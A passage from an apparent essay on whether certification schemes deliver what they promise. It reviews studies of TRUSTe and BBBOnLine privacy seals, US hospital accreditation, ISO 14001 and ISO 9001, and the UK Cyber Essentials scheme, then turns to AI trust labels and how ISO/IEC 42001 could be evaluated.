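In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a US certifier, to show that they met its privacy rules. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked how those sites behaved, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. He sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware.

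| Among about half a million popular sites | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

The earlier example of the CV tools showed that a lenient certifier's pass can be nearly worthless. The TRUSTe seal was even evidence against a site, because untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have it. A user who saw the seal should have lowered the odds that the site was trustworthy from about 39:1 to about 17:1.

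Sites with seals tend to be more complicated, which gives them more ways to fail an automatic test. But when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the TRUSTe sites were still significantly worse than the uncertified ones. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), repeats the main finding and adds that search engines' adverts tended to lead to less safe sites than their ordinary results did.

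TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants told it about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less informative as it spread. None of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% of the January 2000 list and 3.4% of the January 2006 list. He had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour since each list. He thinks reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites later profited from it because users were slow to notice.

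TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both this and Edelman's findings could be true, because the sites may have improved to get the seal and still been worse than average, like the careless companies that cut their faults from ten to six.

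TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how much email a site could send or stop it from offering spyware, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This is a partial defence of TRUSTe's examiners, but it doesn't help a user who took the seal to mean the site was safe.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, compared with the seven or so expected from the rate among other sites. A result that good would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that sites with the seal were more trustworthy.

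Strictness also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the scheme to new applicants.

### Hospitals, and the week the inspectors come

To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, American hospitals must get accreditation from a private body or pass an inspection by a state agency. Hospital accreditation is closer to what other industries call certification, because the accreditor examines the hospital itself. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions. The study adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and for the hospitals' size, type and location.

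| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions but significantly worse ratings from patients. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which dominates the market, did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

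Lam and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that accreditation isn't associated with lower mortality. Accredited hospitals had an estimated four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients than state-inspected ones. That gap missed the significance threshold, which was strict because the study made four comparisons, but the data are compatible with anything from one to eight fewer deaths. Even a real gap could come from which hospitals get accredited. Accredited hospitals are generally larger, and 93% of the state-inspected ones had fewer than 100 beds, a difference that statistical adjustment may not fully remove.

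The study also can't show what would happen without inspections, because Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspection. State agencies inspect hospitals every year without warning, whereas private accreditors only have to visit every three years. Private accreditation didn't look much better than state inspection.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. Inspectors look mainly at staffing, policies and procedures, so researchers can fairly ask whether those improved. But patients want to know whether they are more likely to survive, and if better procedures don't affect that, the standard needs changing.

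Other hospital studies disagree with each other. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies that measured patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five didn't. However, the favourable results on mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of those studies compared hospitals that met more of the standards with those that met fewer, which doesn't show what accreditation itself achieves.

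*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a stronger design, with a comparison group followed over time. It found no significant improvement overall, and hospital deaths rose. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started receiving sicker patients, but they don't think this fully explains the rise, because deaths from heart attacks rose too.

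*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids most of the selection problem by comparing hospitals with themselves. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, so patients can't choose to be admitted during an inspection. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment, the difference was about one death per 1,000 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% during inspection weeks and 6.41% in the surrounding weeks.

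To check whether this was luck, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real dates produced a larger fall than 99.5% of the shuffles. The researchers found no significant change in infections or other safety measures, so it isn't clear what staff did differently. But the improvement ended when the inspection did, which suggests the inspectors saw the hospital in an unusually good week.

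### Certificates for environmental and quality management

Studies of older ISO management standards are the closest guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 might achieve, because those standards share its basic structure. One of them, ISO 14001, covers environmental management and, like the AI standard, mainly applies to a company's processes.

*Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) studied more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, 298 of which had ISO 14001 certificates. Plants that the environmental regulator had recently fined were more likely to get certified, so the certificate didn't just attract companies that were already clean. Blackman then matched the certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found that the regulator later fined both groups equally often. Fines reflect only the violations that inspectors catch, so the study could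 have missed a small improvement, but it found no sign of a large or lasting one.

A Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, followed 66 firms with an environmental management system and 50 without one for 12 years. After accounting for whether firms were already improving before they adopted the system, it found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. A modest effect would have been hard to detect with so few firms.

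Averages like these may hide a difference between companies that follow the standard and companies that only hold the certificate. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities as a group had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only the certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well performed better.

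Suppose a quarter of certified plants follow the standard properly and cut pollution by 12%, while the rest change nothing. The average cut is then 3%, which a study can easily miss. An outsider can't tell which plants follow the standard properly, because they all hold the same certificate. Selection may still explain part of the result, since well-run plants may both follow standards properly and pollute less anyway.

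Some studies of ISO 14001 are more favourable. Among those Blackman reviews, one US study found that certified air polluters cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Another US study found that adopting an environmental management system reduced toxic emissions, but that certifying the system had no additional effect. If that holds generally, a company could get most of the benefit without the certificate, though it would have no simple way to prove it to customers.

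The strongest case for a management certificate comes from ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those that didn't. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay also grew faster.

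The study is good evidence that certified companies prospered, but not that their products improved, which would give customers more reason to trust the certificate. Many large customers buy only from suppliers certified to ISO 9001, so a company could grow because the certificate let it win orders that would otherwise have gone to rivals. A company that expected to grow may also have been more willing to pay for certification.

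### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for basic cybersecurity measures, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. At the standard level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

In 2024 a minister said that the UK's Cyber Essentials certification scheme improves security and that "we can now prove that it does". Her evidence, in the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. But just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. That 0.6% probably cared more about security than the rest before they applied.

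Selection alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose careful organisations make one claim per 1,000 each year and careless ones make 25, whether or not they hold a certificate. If 97% of certified organisations are careful and 85% of the others are careless, certified organisations make 1.7 claims per 1,000 and the others 21.4, so certified organisations make 92% fewer. Those assumptions are extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain everything, but nobody can tell from the 92% alone how much it explains.

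Small British organisations can get some cyber insurance free with their certificate, which might also affect the figure. If the data include those policies, some holders may have made no claim because they forgot they were covered.

The minister added that organisations that require their suppliers to get certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. This is more interesting, because some of those suppliers wouldn't have sought certification voluntarily. But a customer that demands certificates probably also checks its suppliers in other ways. A better test would measure how suppliers' incidents changed after the demand, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar suppliers whose customers made no such demand.

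If certified customers make fewer claims for any reason, an insurer can charge them less. But the government would need to know whether certification itself reduces claims before requiring all five million organisations to get certified.

### What the better schemes have in common

| Scheme | How it checks | What researchers or officials found |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly the applicant's own account; two certificates revoked in ten years | Certified sites were untrustworthy more than twice as often |
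| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed evaluation of each applicant | Certified sites may have been slightly better |
| US hospital accreditation | Site visits at least every three years | Little difference from state-inspected hospitals |
| ISO 14001 | Outside audits of management | Mixed, with several studies finding no difference |
| ISO 9001 | Outside audits of management | Certified companies survived and grew more |
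| Cyber Essentials | A reviewed questionnaire, with tests at the higher level | Far fewer insurance claims, for unknown reasons |

The comparison between TRUSTe and BBBOnLine is the most useful, because they certified the same kind of business at the same time and Edelman tested both in the same way. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, whereas at TRUSTe's rate about 16 would have been. That gap is very unlikely to be chance. Both schemes charged the sites they certified, and their maximum fees were similar, so payment by the client can't explain the difference on its own. The most likely explanation is that BBBOnLine was stricter about which sites it admitted. The Better Business Bureau also had a reliability seal, with some 50,000 members, and it scrutinised each of them less. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the ones with its privacy seal.

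The evidence for repeated inspection comes mainly from the hospitals that did better while inspectors were on site, and from the Gujarat experiment, where re-checks were part of a package that worked. But hospitals that state agencies inspected every year had no fewer deaths than hospitals whose accreditors might visit only every three years. Frequent visits may not help much if inspectors check the wrong things.

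A certifier's refusal rate is informative only if outsiders know something about who applied. TRUSTe turned away 12% of applicants, but the sites it certified were still worse than average. If one applicant in six was untrustworthy, and TRUSTe refused only untrustworthy ones, about 5% of its certified sites would still have been untrustworthy, close to the share Edelman found.

Cyber Essentials doesn't fit the pattern, because it has one of the lighter examinations but the most impressive figure. This is possibly because its requirements block common attacks directly, while an environmental policy reduces pollution only if someone acts on it. A standard's requirements could matter as much as how strictly the certifier checks them.

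Six schemes are too few to settle this. They differ in who applied, what the certifier checked and what researchers counted as success, so nobody can separate the effect of one feature from the effects of the others. The cases show that a scheme can last for years, with well-known clients and outside examiners, even if the organisations it certifies are no better than others.

### How people read AI labels

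A label can only affect buyers' choices if they notice and believe it. In an early study of AI labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302. A certification label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but are less effective at easing worries about how well the system works.

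Later results are less consistent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, calls the evidence on labels mixed and cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. It describes one possible explanation, that a label raises trust in a system people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. This could explain some of the differences between studies if their participants started with different levels of trust.

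People also disagree about who should issue the labels. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others cared less about who issued the label as long as the result was correct, though users can rarely check that for themselves.

Most of this research measures whether labels increase trust, but more trust is good only when the system deserves it. The TRUSTe seal apparently increased trust, since one client credited it with a rise in registrations. In a more useful experiment, researchers would show some people a certificate for a company's management and others a certificate for test results on the product itself, then ask each group what they think the examiners checked. If both groups trust the product equally, the management certificate is misleading people. Judging by the news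 coverage of IBM's certificate, some people probably would be misled.

### Finding out whether ISO/IEC 42001 works

There is no established evidence yet on whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI failures than other companies. The standard is about three years old, so few holders, if any, have completed a full certificate term. Researchers also lack a good record of AI failures, comparable to the fines Blackman could count or the deaths Lam and colleagues could count. For example, most people whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects never find out.

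For hiring tools, researchers could measure the outcome themselves with the name test. Suppose the ratio between groups typically varies by about 0.05 from one company's tool to another's, and certification raises it by 0.03. A study of 44 certified and 44 uncertified companies would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer would need far more companies, because most tools never lead to a claim, while the test gives a figure for every tool.

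A government could remove the selection problem by offering to pay for small companies' certificates and choosing the companies by lottery. If 88 applied, it could choose 44 and ask the others to wait a year. Researchers would run the name test on all 88 tools at the start and end of the year. All the companies would have wanted a certificate, so if the winners' tools improved clearly more than the others', certification would be the most likely reason.
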